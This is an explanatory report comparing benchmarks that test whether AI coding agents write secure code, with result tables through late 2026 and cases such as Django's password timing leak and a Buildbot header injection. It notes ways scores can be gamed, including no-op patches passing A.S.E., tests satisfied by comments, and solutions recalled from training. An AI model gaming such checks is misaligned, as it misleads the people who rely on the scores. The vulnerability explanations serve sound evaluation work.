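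The highest security score among the 26 models was 48.0 out of 100, from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an open model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most patches that applied cleanly and passed basic checks, with a quality score of 92.4, but it scored 34.8 on security, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 46.7. The models had the most difficulty with path traversal, the flaw in the careless importer.

In A.S.E., a patch passes on "quality" if it fits into the project and has valid syntax, and it earns the security point if the number of alerts goes down. The code doesn't have to work, so a patch that does nothing could receive full marks. CWEval was built to avoid this problem.

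The overall score is also hard to interpret because 10% of it rewards consistency across three runs. OpenAI's o3 failed almost every task, scoring 0.36 on both security and quality. Because it failed consistently, it scored 98.9 for stability, which accounts for nearly all of its overall score of 10.2.

The table compares the five benchmarks. The line counts come from Wu and colleagues, who counted only the 71 C and Python tasks in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*

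| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model writes | Languages | Average lines | Function tested | Security judged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) | 89 | The rest of a short program | C, Python, Verilog | 20 | No | CodeQL and manual reading |
| CWEval (January 2025) | 119 | One function | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 10 | Yes | Security tests |
| BaxBench (February 2025) | 392 | A web backend | Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust | Not given | Yes | Exploits |
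| SecRepoBench (April 2025) | 318 | Part of a function in a real project | C, C++ | Not given | Yes | An input that crashed the old code |
| A.S.E. (August 2025) | 120 | A missing part of a real web project | PHP, Python, Go, JavaScript, Java | 36 | No | Static rules for each flaw |

SecRepoBench and A.S.E. use real repositories, but a person has already decided where the new code goes and roughly how much is needed. An agent adding a feature makes those decisions itself and may have to change several files. SusVibes and SecureVibeBench therefore give agents larger changes to make in real projects and run functional and security tests on the result. The average SusVibes solution is 175 lines long. LSCBench, from October 2026, includes tasks that remove an average of 4,120 lines and leave the agent to rebuild them.

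## Do agents repeat the security mistakes that human programmers made?

When the developers of an open-source project fix a vulnerability, the repository's history keeps the flawed code, the repair and often a new test that detects the flaw. Two benchmarks, SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, use these records to give agents requests for features that human programmers once implemented with a security flaw. The graders then check the agent's code for the same flaw.

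Agents often repeated human programmers' security mistakes. In SusVibes, 79.3% of the working solutions from the agent with the highest functional pass rate were insecure. In SecureVibeBench, about half of the best agent's working solutions were vulnerable or raised a new security warning. Both benchmarks include only features that a human had already implemented insecurely, so these figures don't show that agents are worse than people at avoiding such flaws.

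### A flaw in Django's password check

One of the tasks in SusVibes is based on a past flaw in Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. Django stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a value computed from the password that is hard to turn back into it. When someone logs in, Django hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. The hashing is deliberately slow, so that someone who steals the hashes cannot test guesses quickly.

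That slowness can give information away. If a visitor enters a username that does not exist, Django has no hash to compare, but it runs the slow computation anyway, since a quick refusal would reveal that the name is unknown. Some real accounts have no usable password, for example because the person logs in through another service. For those accounts, the function verify_password() used to reject any password immediately. The result was correct, but it came sooner than for a nonexistent username, so an attacker who timed the responses could tell that the account was real. Knowing which usernames are real helps with phishing and with trying passwords stolen from other sites. Django's developers fixed the flaw by running the slow computation for these accounts too.

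### How a fix becomes a task

Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes by working backwards from repairs like this one. They started with more than 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes from the previous ten years, drawn from two existing collections, ReposVul and MoreFixes. About 2,000 of these came from Python projects. They kept a fix only if the code runs on Python 3.7 or later and the developers had also changed the project's tests, which left about 450.

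A fix of this kind supplies most of what a task needs. In the Django case, the developers changed a file of hashing functions and the file that tests them. The tests they added detect the flaw, so they become the security tests, and the tests that already existed become the functional tests. The change to the code shows which feature contained the flaw.

The designers then restore the repository to the commit just before the fix and have SWE-agent delete the feature. SWE-agent deletes every line that the fix would change, plus enough surrounding code to make up a complete unit, here the function verify_password(). Because the code is deleted from the flawed version, the files that the tested agent sees contain nothing from the fix. The designers also remove the commit history, where the agent could otherwise look up the original code.

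Another instance of SWE-agent reads the deleted code and writes a request for it in the style of a GitHub issue. It is instructed to describe what should work but not how to build it, to name any functions the tests will call, and not to mention security.

A request written from flawed code could omit unrelated behaviour that the developers' fix also added, which would make the task unfair because no agent could guess it. The designers therefore have SWE-agent match each line of the repaired code to something in the request or to a reasonable inference from it. If a line goes beyond the request, they delete a larger part of the project, write a new request and check again. "Reasonable inference" has to be interpreted broadly, because the agent must realise that response times matter in a password check even though the request doesn't mention them.

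Finally, the designers run the tests on three versions of the project and keep the task only if the results match this pattern:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired feature | Pass | Pass |

If the tests passed with the feature removed, the agent would have nothing to do. The other two rows, like CWEval's paired solutions, confirm that the security tests can distinguish a vulnerable solution from a secure one that also works. In SusVibes, the project's developers wrote both solutions.

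Of roughly 420 candidate tasks, 200 passed these test runs. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would accept secure solutions that differed from the developers' own. They rewrote tests that were too closely tied to one solution, and 186 tasks remained. The first version of the benchmark, described on the code page for LeiLiLab's *SusVibes*, had 200 tasks from 108 projects and slightly different figures.

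The 186 tasks come from 100 projects, which average 236,000 lines of code. On average, the security fix accounts for about 30 of the repaired feature's 175 lines, and each task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. The tasks cover 79 CWE types, compared with four in A.S.E. The 79 include injection, weak cryptography, missing access checks and input that makes a program run forever.

### What the agents wrote

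Zhao and colleagues tested four models, each in three harnesses. The agents could run their code, read the results and revise, in up to 200 steps. Each agent had one attempt per task, since a vibe coder usually wants working code straight away.

Although the requests didn't mention security, every agent in the main experiment received a short, general reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". In separate tests with more specific hints, most of the working code was still insecure.

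Each cell in the table gives the functional pass rate, the joint pass rate and the secure share of working code, all in percent.

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 / 11.8 / 21 | 53.2 / 11.8 / 22 | 41.4 / 5.9 / 14 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5 / 5.4 / 25 | 36.0 / 9.1 / 25 | 40.3 / 8.6 / 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3 / 6.5 / 36 | 19.9 / 8.1 / 41 | 12.9 / 3.8 / 29 |
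| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1 / 12.9 / 35 | 50.5 / 10.8 / 21 | 34.9 / 6.5 / 19 |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet got the most features working. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro got 37 fewer working, but it had the most features that both worked and were secure, two more than with Claude 4 Sonnet. In all 12 combinations of agent and model, fewer than half of the working features were secure.

All four models date from 2025, so the table is a baseline and not a measure of current agents.

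Features that span several files were harder to get working. Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent produced working solutions for 87 of the 130 single-file tasks, but only 19 of the 56 that needed changes to two or more files. The effect on security is less clear. Of Claude's working solutions, 20 of 87 were secure for single-file tasks and 2 of 19 for multi-file tasks. Gemini 3 Pro in the same harness showed almost no difference, with 19 of 54 secure for single-file tasks and 5 of 15 for multi-file tasks.

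### Comparing models on the same tasks

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest secure share in every column of the table, but it isn't necessarily the best at avoiding security flaws, because it also got the fewest features to work. Those features may have been the simplest, with fewer ways to introduce a flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet's larger set of working solutions probably includes harder features, which may also be harder to secure.

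Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by looking only at tasks that all four models had solved. For each model, they calculated the secure share on those tasks within each harness, then averaged over the three harnesses:

| Model | Secure share on commonly solved tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.3% |

The order hardly changes, so easier tasks do not fully explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead. The model that wrote working code most often was also the least likely to make it secure. Gemini 3 Pro got two to three times as many features to work as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but scored lower on this measure.

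The exact ranking deserves little weight, though, because few tasks were solved by all four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved between 24 and 37 tasks depending on the harness, so the common set can be no larger than that, and a single solution shifts a model's share in one harness by about three percentage points or more. Gemini 3 Pro's result also varied a lot between harnesses. It had the best score of the four models in SWE-agent, at 36.4%, but fell behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other two. The overall level is more reliable than the ranking, with about 70% to 80% of solutions insecure even on features that every model could build.

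The models also had different weak points. Kimi K2 did best on cryptography, and Gemini 3 Pro did best on access control. On access-control tasks in developer tools, a third of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were secure, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In AI applications, half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's working solutions were secure and none of Claude 4 Sonnet's were. Such narrow categories contain few tasks, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

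### The step that ordinary use does not need

For the Django task, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version of verify_password() that accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones. But it returns immediately when an account has no usable password, the same mistake that Django's developers had already fixed. Someone who tried the login page would have no reason to notice, because the page gives the right answer and the only sign of the flaw is a small difference in response time.

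Zhao and colleagues describe three other cases in detail. One comes from Buildbot, a tool that automatically builds and tests software. The agent had to restore the code that sends users to the right page after they log in or out. Its code copied the destination address into the header of the server's response without removing line breaks. Browsers read each line of a header as a separate instruction, so an attacker could craft an address that added an instruction, such as one to store a cookie the attacker had chosen. The developers' fix cuts the address off at the first line break.

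An agent working on Wagtail, a system for managing website content, wrote the function that turns links from the text editor into links on the page. The function accepted any address, including those that run a script instead of opening a page. A person with an editor's account could therefore add a link that runs a script with an administrator's rights when the administrator clicks it. The repaired version allows only safe types of address.

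The third case is from aiohttp-session, a library that keeps users logged in to a website. Its sessions should stop working after they reach a maximum age. SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored the maximum age and read the session's creation time, but never used them to check whether the session had expired. A copied login cookie would still work months later. In principle, this flaw is easier to notice than the others, because an owner who set a short limit and waited would see that the session still worked. The project's functional tests did not catch it.

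In all four cases, the agent built the visible part of the feature correctly but left out a step that makes no difference to an honest user. The flaw in the document importer and the missing position check in hunspell follow the same pattern. The original developers had left out the same steps, and each project got a test for the omission only after someone discovered it.

### Going back to the original mistake

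In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that SusVibes starts too late in a project's history. It uses the commit just before a fix, but a programmer usually introduced the flaw much earlier. Suppose someone wrote the document importer in 2018 and a colleague fixed its path traversal flaw in 2023. SusVibes would give the agent the 2023 version of the project without the importer. By then the project might have a helper function for safe file paths, and other features might show how the importer should behave. The programmer in 2018 had neither and was perhaps responding to a much simpler request.

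The later starting point is reasonable for measuring how well an agent adds features to a mature project, but the objection matters when testing whether an agent repeats a human's mistake under the same conditions. For that test, Chen and colleagues needed the commit that introduced each vulnerability, which projects rarely record.

They started with 4,993 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that also supplied the flaws for SecRepoBench, and from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws. Each comes with an input that triggers it.

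To trace the origin of a flaw, they first used a fast method called B-SZZ, which searches the project's history for the commit that last changed the lines the fix later modified. This gave a plausible candidate for 1,632 vulnerabilities, but such candidates are often wrong because the last person to touch a line may only have reformatted it.

They therefore tested each candidate by running the program on the triggering input at three points in its history. The fixed version had to withstand the input, which confirms that the test works. The candidate version had to fail, and the version just before it had to withstand the input. If all three results hold, that commit introduced the flaw. The check removed 84% of the candidates, leaving 254 vulnerabilities.

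The designers dropped another 22 because they could not get usable functional tests or a static analysis for them, which left 232. They then removed tasks they considered too complex, requests that gave away parts of the original code, and tasks whose test results they could not read reliably. The final benchmark has 105 tasks from 41 projects, including curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, and the programming language Lua.

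The agent starts with the project as it was just before the flawed commit. GPT-4.1 wrote each request from the commit message, the programmer's code change and any related issue, and was instructed not to mention vulnerabilities. The requests average 200 words. The original changes average 42.5 lines, about a quarter the size of a SusVibes feature.

### Four outcomes

SusVibes tests for one known flaw per task, so it can miss a new flaw that the agent introduces. Chen and colleagues tried to catch such flaws by adding scans with Semgrep, a static analysis tool with more than 2,400 rules. They scanned each project before and after the agent's change and looked for new warnings. They then sorted each solution into one of four classes. The last column shows results for the best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

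| Outcome | Meaning | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | The code behaves differently from the programmer's version in at least one functional test | 53.3% |
| Correct but vulnerable | The code works, but the known input still triggers the original flaw | 22.9%, including suspicious code |
| Correct but suspicious | The code works and withstands the known input, but static analysis gives a new warning | Included in the 22.9% |
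| Correct and secure | The code works, withstands the input and causes no new warning | 23.8% |

Of the 105 solutions, 56 were incorrect, 24 worked but were vulnerable or suspicious, and 25 were correct and secure. This means 51% of the working solutions were secure. Suspicious solutions made up only 4.9% of all attempts in the main experiment, so most of the 24 probably contained the original flaw.

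The "suspicious" label is weak evidence by itself. The researchers read 120 flagged programs and judged 11.4% to be vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. The programmers' own changes triggered some of the same warnings. When the researchers counted only warnings absent from the programmer's version, the suspicious share fell from 4.9% to 2.6%.

No other agent reached a joint pass rate of 20%. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5 each had 19.0%, five tasks behind the leader. Claude Code and Codex wrote working code about as often as the best agent, or slightly more often, but less of it was secure. Aider, an open-source harness, did poorly with every model, averaging 6.7%. It often loaded so many files that it left the model no room to reply, and then submitted nothing.

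As in SusVibes, writing working code and writing secure code were partly separate skills. With SWE-agent and OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced working solutions at similar rates, between 39% and 43% of tasks. But DeepSeek's solutions both worked and were secure on around 14% of tasks, compared with around 9% for Claude. About a third of DeepSeek's working solutions were therefore secure, compared with less than a quarter of Claude's. Each combination of model and agent framework was run only once on 105 tasks, so small differences between agents may not replicate.

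### An old mistake and a new one

One task, from rawspeed, a library that reads photographs in cameras' raw formats, shows a repeated mistake in detail. The programmer had to keep calculated values within the range of a whole-number type. The original code replaced values below the range with the minimum, but for values above it, the code used an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. A crafted image could push a value over the limit and shut the program down.

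OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the same thing. Aider with DeepSeek-V3.1 limited the values at both ends before the assertion, so the crafted image had no effect. The model's reasoning during the task included the question of what would happen to a value outside the range.

It is hard to blame the agent entirely, however, because the request was to raise low values to the minimum and "ensure (with an assert)" that values did not exceed the maximum. An agent that followed this wording closely would reproduce the programmer's flaw. GPT-4.1 had been shown the flawed code when it wrote the request, which passed the designers' checks because it neither mentioned security nor contained any code. For tasks like this one, a "vulnerable" result partly reflects the agent following a bad specification. Real users can write bad specifications too, but an agent that follows one is repeating a mistake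 already in the request.

In another case, the agent created a risk that the programmer had not. The task was to write some output to a temporary directory, and the programmer did this with one call to an existing function. SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 added a step that nobody had requested, passing a command to the operating system to make sure that the directory existed. Semgrep flagged the solution because running commands from inside a program can let an attacker insert others. A test for the original flaw could not have detected this problem, because the programmer's code had nothing comparable.

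### What each benchmark can detect

| | SusVibes | SecureVibeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 186 from 100 Python projects | 105 from 41 C and C++ projects |
| Starting point | Just before the fix, with the feature removed | Just before the commit that introduced the flaw |
| Average reference solution | 175 lines | 42.5 lines |
| Weaknesses | 79 types | 11 types, mainly memory errors |
| Security check | Tests based on the developers' fix | An input that triggers the original flaw, plus static analysis |
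| Best joint pass rate | 12.9% | 23.8% |

The two best scores come from different models, languages and kinds of task, so the gap between them does not show that agents improved or that C is safer than Python.

SusVibes covers flaws in the rules of an application, such as who may log in, how long a session lasts and which links a page may contain. These flaws don't crash the program, so the fuzzing behind SecureVibeBench would not normally find them. They are also closer to the risks of a typical vibe-coded product, which is more likely to be a web application than an image decoder in C. Its tasks also involve larger features, which leave more decisions to the agent.

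SecureVibeBench comes closer than SusVibes to the situation in which the programmer made the mistake, and its static analysis gives at least a rough indication of new risks. SusVibes has no such check, so its 21% secure share for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet is more likely to be too high than too low, unless its security tests also reject many secure solutions.

Chen and colleagues present their design as a fair comparison of humans and agents. It matches the conditions better, but like SusVibes it includes only tasks that a human had got wrong, so the programmers scored 0% on security, and every agent beat them.

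That result would be misleading, because a benchmark made only from programmers' failures gives the original programmers a score of zero. Suppose programmers get a certain kind of feature wrong one time in five. A new group of programmers would get four out of five of the benchmark's features right. An agent that got half of them right would look much better than the humans in the benchmark but would be much worse than the average programmer. To compare agents with programmers, researchers would have to give the same requests to programmers who had never seen the code, and neither team did.

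## Have the models of 2026 closed the gap between working and secure code?

The agents in the SusVibes paper ran on models from 2025, and the best got 57% of the requested features working. The leading agents of late 2026 get far more working, and a larger share of their working code is secure. But on tasks where a security mistake is likely, most of it is still vulnerable. On LSCBench, between 18% and 28% of each agent's working solutions were secure. When the security company Endor Labs ran newer models on SusVibes tasks, the three leading agents of September 2026 reached 42% to 44%.

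### One vulnerability, three sizes

Wu and colleagues built LSCBench from 150 scenarios, each a real project with a known vulnerability, a fix and both kinds of tests. Of these, 115 come from public CVE records. Five security experts created the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. The scenarios span seven languages and 24 CWE types.

Each scenario becomes three tasks. For the function task, Wu and colleagues blank out the functions that the fix changed, and the agent fills them in. For the file task, they delete every file that the fix touched. For the repository task, they usually delete up to 8,000 lines around the flaw, which in 68 scenarios is the project's entire source code. On average, the function, file and repository tasks remove 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines. A few huge files raise these averages, and half of the file tasks remove 480 lines or fewer.

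One scenario comes from a Java application that mounts drives, or connects them to a server's file system. The application runs an operating-system command with details that users have saved, such as the drive's path. In the function task, the agent writes only the method that builds and runs the command. In the file task, it writes the whole mount service, and in the repository task, it also writes the surrounding package. Each request specifies what the command must do but not how the program should start it.

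That choice determines whether the code is secure. If the program joins the details into one line of text for the system's command interpreter, someone can save a path that contains a second command, and the server will run it. Passing the details as a list of separate arguments prevents this because they never go through the interpreter. On the file task, all six models wrote code that passed the functional tests, but Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 built a line of text, while the other four used a list.

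Qwen3.8-Max also drafted the requests from the vulnerable code, without access to the fix and under instructions to include no security guidance. A second agent and the five experts, who could see the fix, then removed wording that required the flaw or gave away the solution. Qwen3.8-Max was also one of the models tested, and several of the paper's authors work on the team that develops Qwen. Its scores fell in the middle of the field, which suggests that these connections gave it little advantage.

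The experts also had to replace the tests for the public vulnerabilities. Many existing tests searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed some of them by adding the right comment. The new security tests attack the running program. To check them, Wu and colleagues pasted the lines of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments and dropped any task whose security tests then passed.

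Broken code rarely passes these security tests because they reach the program the same way the functional tests do, and a test that cannot run counts as failed. Only 40 of 2,700 attempts passed the security tests without working, so the joint rate and LSCBench's version of SecPass are almost equal.

### What six models wrote

GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the other five models ran in Claude Code. Each ran at its highest reasoning setting, with one attempt per task, up to 500 steps and no network access. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the share of the 150 scenarios in which the model's code worked and was secure at all three sizes.

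| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code | Secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 2.0 |

Together the models produced 2,347 working solutions, about one in four of which (574) were secure. Kimi K3 produced the most working solutions but the fewest secure ones, a pattern like Claude 4 Sonnet's in SusVibes. More working solutions don't always mean fewer secure ones, since Claude Fable 5 produced only one fewer working solution than Kimi K3 and 39 more secure ones.

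The models rank in nearly the same order on the 271 tasks that all six got working, so differences in which tasks each model completed don't explain the ranking. On those tasks, the share of solutions that were secure ranges from 17.3% to 27.7%. This comparison is much more reliable than the similar one in SusVibes, which used far fewer tasks.

The scores depend heavily on how Wu and colleagues chose the scenarios. For the public vulnerabilities, they ranked candidates by the number of files and lines in the fix and by the size of the project, then took the hardest in each language. A secure share of 25% therefore reflects performance on difficult cases.

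Claude Fable 5 secured 18 scenarios at all three sizes, another 39 at one or two sizes, and 93 at none. Wu and colleagues conclude that securing a vulnerability at one size is no evidence that the model has fully understood it. Some of the inconsistency could also be luck, since one attempt per task can't show whether a model failed because the task was larger or would have failed half the time at any size.

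### More code, more steps, more models

One might expect an agent with 4,000 lines to write to be more careless about security than one with 150. On LSCBench, the larger tasks mainly cost the agents working code. These are averages over the six models:

| | Function | File | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | 93% | 88% | 80% |
| Joint pass rate | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Secure share of working code | 23% | 22% | 28% |

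The models differ more than the averages suggest. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the joint rate stayed flat or rose from function to repository tasks for only three of the six models, although they write that it did so for all six. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. DeepSeek's rate fell because less of its code worked; the share of its working code that was secure hardly changed.

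On the 52 scenarios that every model got working at every size, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code for 12 as function tasks and 22 as repository tasks, so its improvement does not come from dropping the hard cases. GLM-5.3 fell from 15 to 11 on the same scenarios.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains may arise because an agent writing a whole module decides for itself how data flows and where to check it. An agent filling a gap works inside a structure that once held the vulnerable code, which encourages the same solution. The requests may also contribute, because those for function tasks are the most detailed and their writer had seen only the vulnerable version. In SecureVibeBench's rawspeed task, a similarly detailed request repeated the programmer's flaw in its wording. LSCBench's reviewers checked for this problem, but a subtler bias toward the old design would be hard to remove.

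Taking more steps was not associated with better security either. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest steps per task and produced the most secure solutions, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many steps and produced fewer. Within most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as vulnerable ones. Wu and colleagues infer that agents determine whether code is secure while writing it and don't fix it in a later round of checking. The evidence is only correlational, and task difficulty may confound it because harder tasks probably need more steps. A proper test would give one agent different step limits on the same tasks.

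The models often secured different tasks. Between them, the six models secured 198 of the 450 tasks (44.0%), while the best single model secured 113. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol between them secured 162. Only 19 tasks were secured by all six models, and 252 were secured by none.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a second model reviewing the first could therefore catch more flaws. But the 44% is a ceiling, because reaching it requires someone to pick out the secure solution afterwards. It also reflects six attempts rather than one. Repeated tries raised GPT-4o's score on CWEval, so six attempts by the same model might also have covered many more tasks. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using different models.

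### SusVibes tasks, rerun through 2026

LSCBench gives results for only one point in time, and newer models were already available when it was published. Since February 2026, Endor Labs has tested new models on one set of 200 tasks, taken from the first version of SusVibes. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) introduced the firm's public ranking, the Agent Security League. Endor Labs sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, including one for coding agents, so it stands to gain from results that make agents look unsafe.

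Endor Labs first reran four agents from the SusVibes paper. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet got a functional pass rate of 55.0% and a joint pass rate of 7.5%, compared with 61.0% and 10.5% in the paper's first version. The other three agents' results were closer to the paper's. The reruns support the firm's setup and give a rough idea of how much a score can change when a test is repeated.

Each agent gets one attempt per task, has access to the functional tests, and is told to follow security best practices. Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests depend on details that an agent could hardly guess. It also gives no credit when it judges that the agent copied the solution or recalled it from training. The September percentages are based on 179 tasks.

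The table follows two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, so that mainly the model changes within each. Scores up to May come from Endor Labs' leaderboard, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, as it stood in June, after the firm had corrected the scoring errors described in its *Recall not reasoning*. Later scores come from the firm's reports on single models, such as *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* (Compagna, 2026). All rates are percentages.

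| Date (2026) | Harness | Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Code | Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.3 | 6.1 | 13 |
| February | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7 | 8.4 | 12 |
| March | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 10.6 | 14 |
| April | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 16.8 | 22 |
| May | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7 | 14.5 | 20 |
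| June | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 59.8 | 19.0 | 32 |
| July | Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2 | 19.6 | 24 |
| By September | Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 44 |
| September | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |
| November | Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8 | 36.9 | 57 (not comparable) |
| March | Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | 21.8 | 35 |
| April | Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6 | 22.4 | 36 |
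| By September | Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 30 |
| September | Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |

With Claude Code, the secure share rose from 13% in February to 43% in September, and most of the gain came after May. Codex started higher and gained less, going from 35% in March to 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and then 42% with GPT-6 Astra.

Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calls the September results "a step change" because the share of working code that was secure rose from roughly 30% to roughly 42%. That comparison is between each model and its direct predecessor, Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had already reached 43.9%. The September models got more tasks working than Opus 5 did, but about the same share of their working code was secure.

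Opus 5 produced working code for 132 of the 179 tasks, and 58 of those solutions were secure. Fable 5.1 produced working code for 156, of which 67 were secure. Someone who keeps whatever works would therefore end up with nine more secure features and 15 more vulnerable ones with Fable 5.1 than with Opus 5. Part of the increase in working code comes from the scoring, because Endor Labs threw out 38 of Opus 5's solutions as copied or recalled but only 17 of Fable 5.1's.

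Haynes also notes that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which come from different companies and ran in different harnesses, scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other, and suspects that the limit comes from the problem rather than from any one model. Two results are weak evidence for that, especially since rerunning the same agent can change its score by more than 1.4 points. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) gives Fable 5.1's joint rate as 36.9% instead of 37.4%. That is a change of one task, and it narrows the difference between the two models' secure shares to less than a point.

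Some of the progress shows in individual solutions. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes three tasks that no other agent in the League had solved securely. One comes from Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. The agent had to restore the page that shows the error log, which can contain sensitive data. The original developers had served the log as a static file, and the program serves static files without checking whether the visitor has logged in. Fable 5.1 spent 38 turns reading before it changed anything. It worked out from the file-handling code that static files skip the login check, and it put the log behind that check without changing what a logged-in owner sees.

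More effort does not explain the result. Compagna counted an average of 42 tool calls per task for Fable 5.1 and 75 for Opus 5, which scored lower. GPT-6 Astra used about 1.6 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 14 points higher on both rates, but these are different models, so the extra tokens may not be the cause.

The latest result, from 16 November, is Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Fable 5.2 matches Fable 5.1's joint rate and takes a median of 1.9 minutes per task, compared with 7.2 for Fable 5.1. Dividing SecPass by FuncPass gives a secure share of 57%, which would be the first above half, but it is not comparable with Fable 5.1's share. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions because the model recalled the original fix, so the remaining working code comes from a smaller and different set of tasks. The joint rate is a safer guide,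 although it may also hide some progress, because a removed solution counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task without recalling the fix.

None of these League results covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so the series leaves out the newest models from OpenAI and Google.

Even with higher scores, the code still needs review. Fable 5.1's run cost $672, or about $10 per secure solution, roughly half the figure for Opus 5. But the functional results don't show which 67 of the 156 working solutions are secure. Haynes assumes that reviewing each one takes half an hour at $100 an hour, so checking them all would cost about $7,800. Both the time and the rate are guesses from a firm that sells ways to reduce such review. The argument holds as long as reading code costs more than generating it, and vibe coders avoid that cost by not reading the code.

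### The same model in a different harness

In June, Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and Cursor. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports a functional pass rate of 59.8% in Claude Code and 72.6% in Cursor, and a joint pass rate of 19.0% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor. The secure share of working code was therefore 32% in Claude Code and 40% in Cursor. Compagna writes that roughly seven in ten working solutions in Cursor were still vulnerable, but the correct figure is six in ten, because the 29% joint rate is a share of all tasks.

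Timeouts explain part of the difference, but Compagna found that most of it came from the quality of the code. On 25 tasks, only Cursor produced a secure solution. On 13 of these, Claude Code's solution worked but was vulnerable. The reverse happened on three tasks.

One of the 25 tasks, taken from the website system Wagtail, required the agent to rebuild the code for web forms, including the help text that editors write for visitors. In Cursor, the agent found the project's function for making markup harmless and applied it to the help text. The same model running in Claude Code output the text unchanged, so an editor could insert a script in it.

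A harness can affect security by accident, as it did in a task from LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. The agent had to write a store that saves each item as a file in one folder, using the user's name for the item as the file name. As in the document importer, the code must check that names don't point outside the folder. The agent's first draft in Claude Code included that check everywhere, even in the function that lists items whose names start with given text. Claude Code rejected the edit because the agent had not yet opened the file. The agent then rewrote the file and left the check out of the listing function.

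Cursor's version kept it, but Claude Code's left it out, which Compagna counts as a security miss. The omission may have been harmless, because by Compagna's account a hostile name in Claude Code's version would have matched nothing.

The gap of ten percentage points in the joint pass rate equals about 18 tasks, well above the three-point difference in Endor Labs' rerun of SWE-agent. But each harness was run only once, and Cursor was switching between versions of the model with and without extended reasoning during the test. No harness is best for all the models in the League. Each cell gives the functional pass rate, the joint pass rate and the secure share, in percent.

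| Model | Claude Code or Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.1 / 9.5 / 22 (Claude Code) | 27.9 / 5.6 / 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 / 10.6 / 14 (Claude Code) | 84.9 / 11.2 / 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 / 16.8 / 22 (Claude Code) | 79.9 / 18.4 / 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7 / 14.5 / 20 (Claude Code) | 75.4 / 20.7 / 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6 / 22.4 / 36 (Codex) | 84.9 / 24.0 / 28 |
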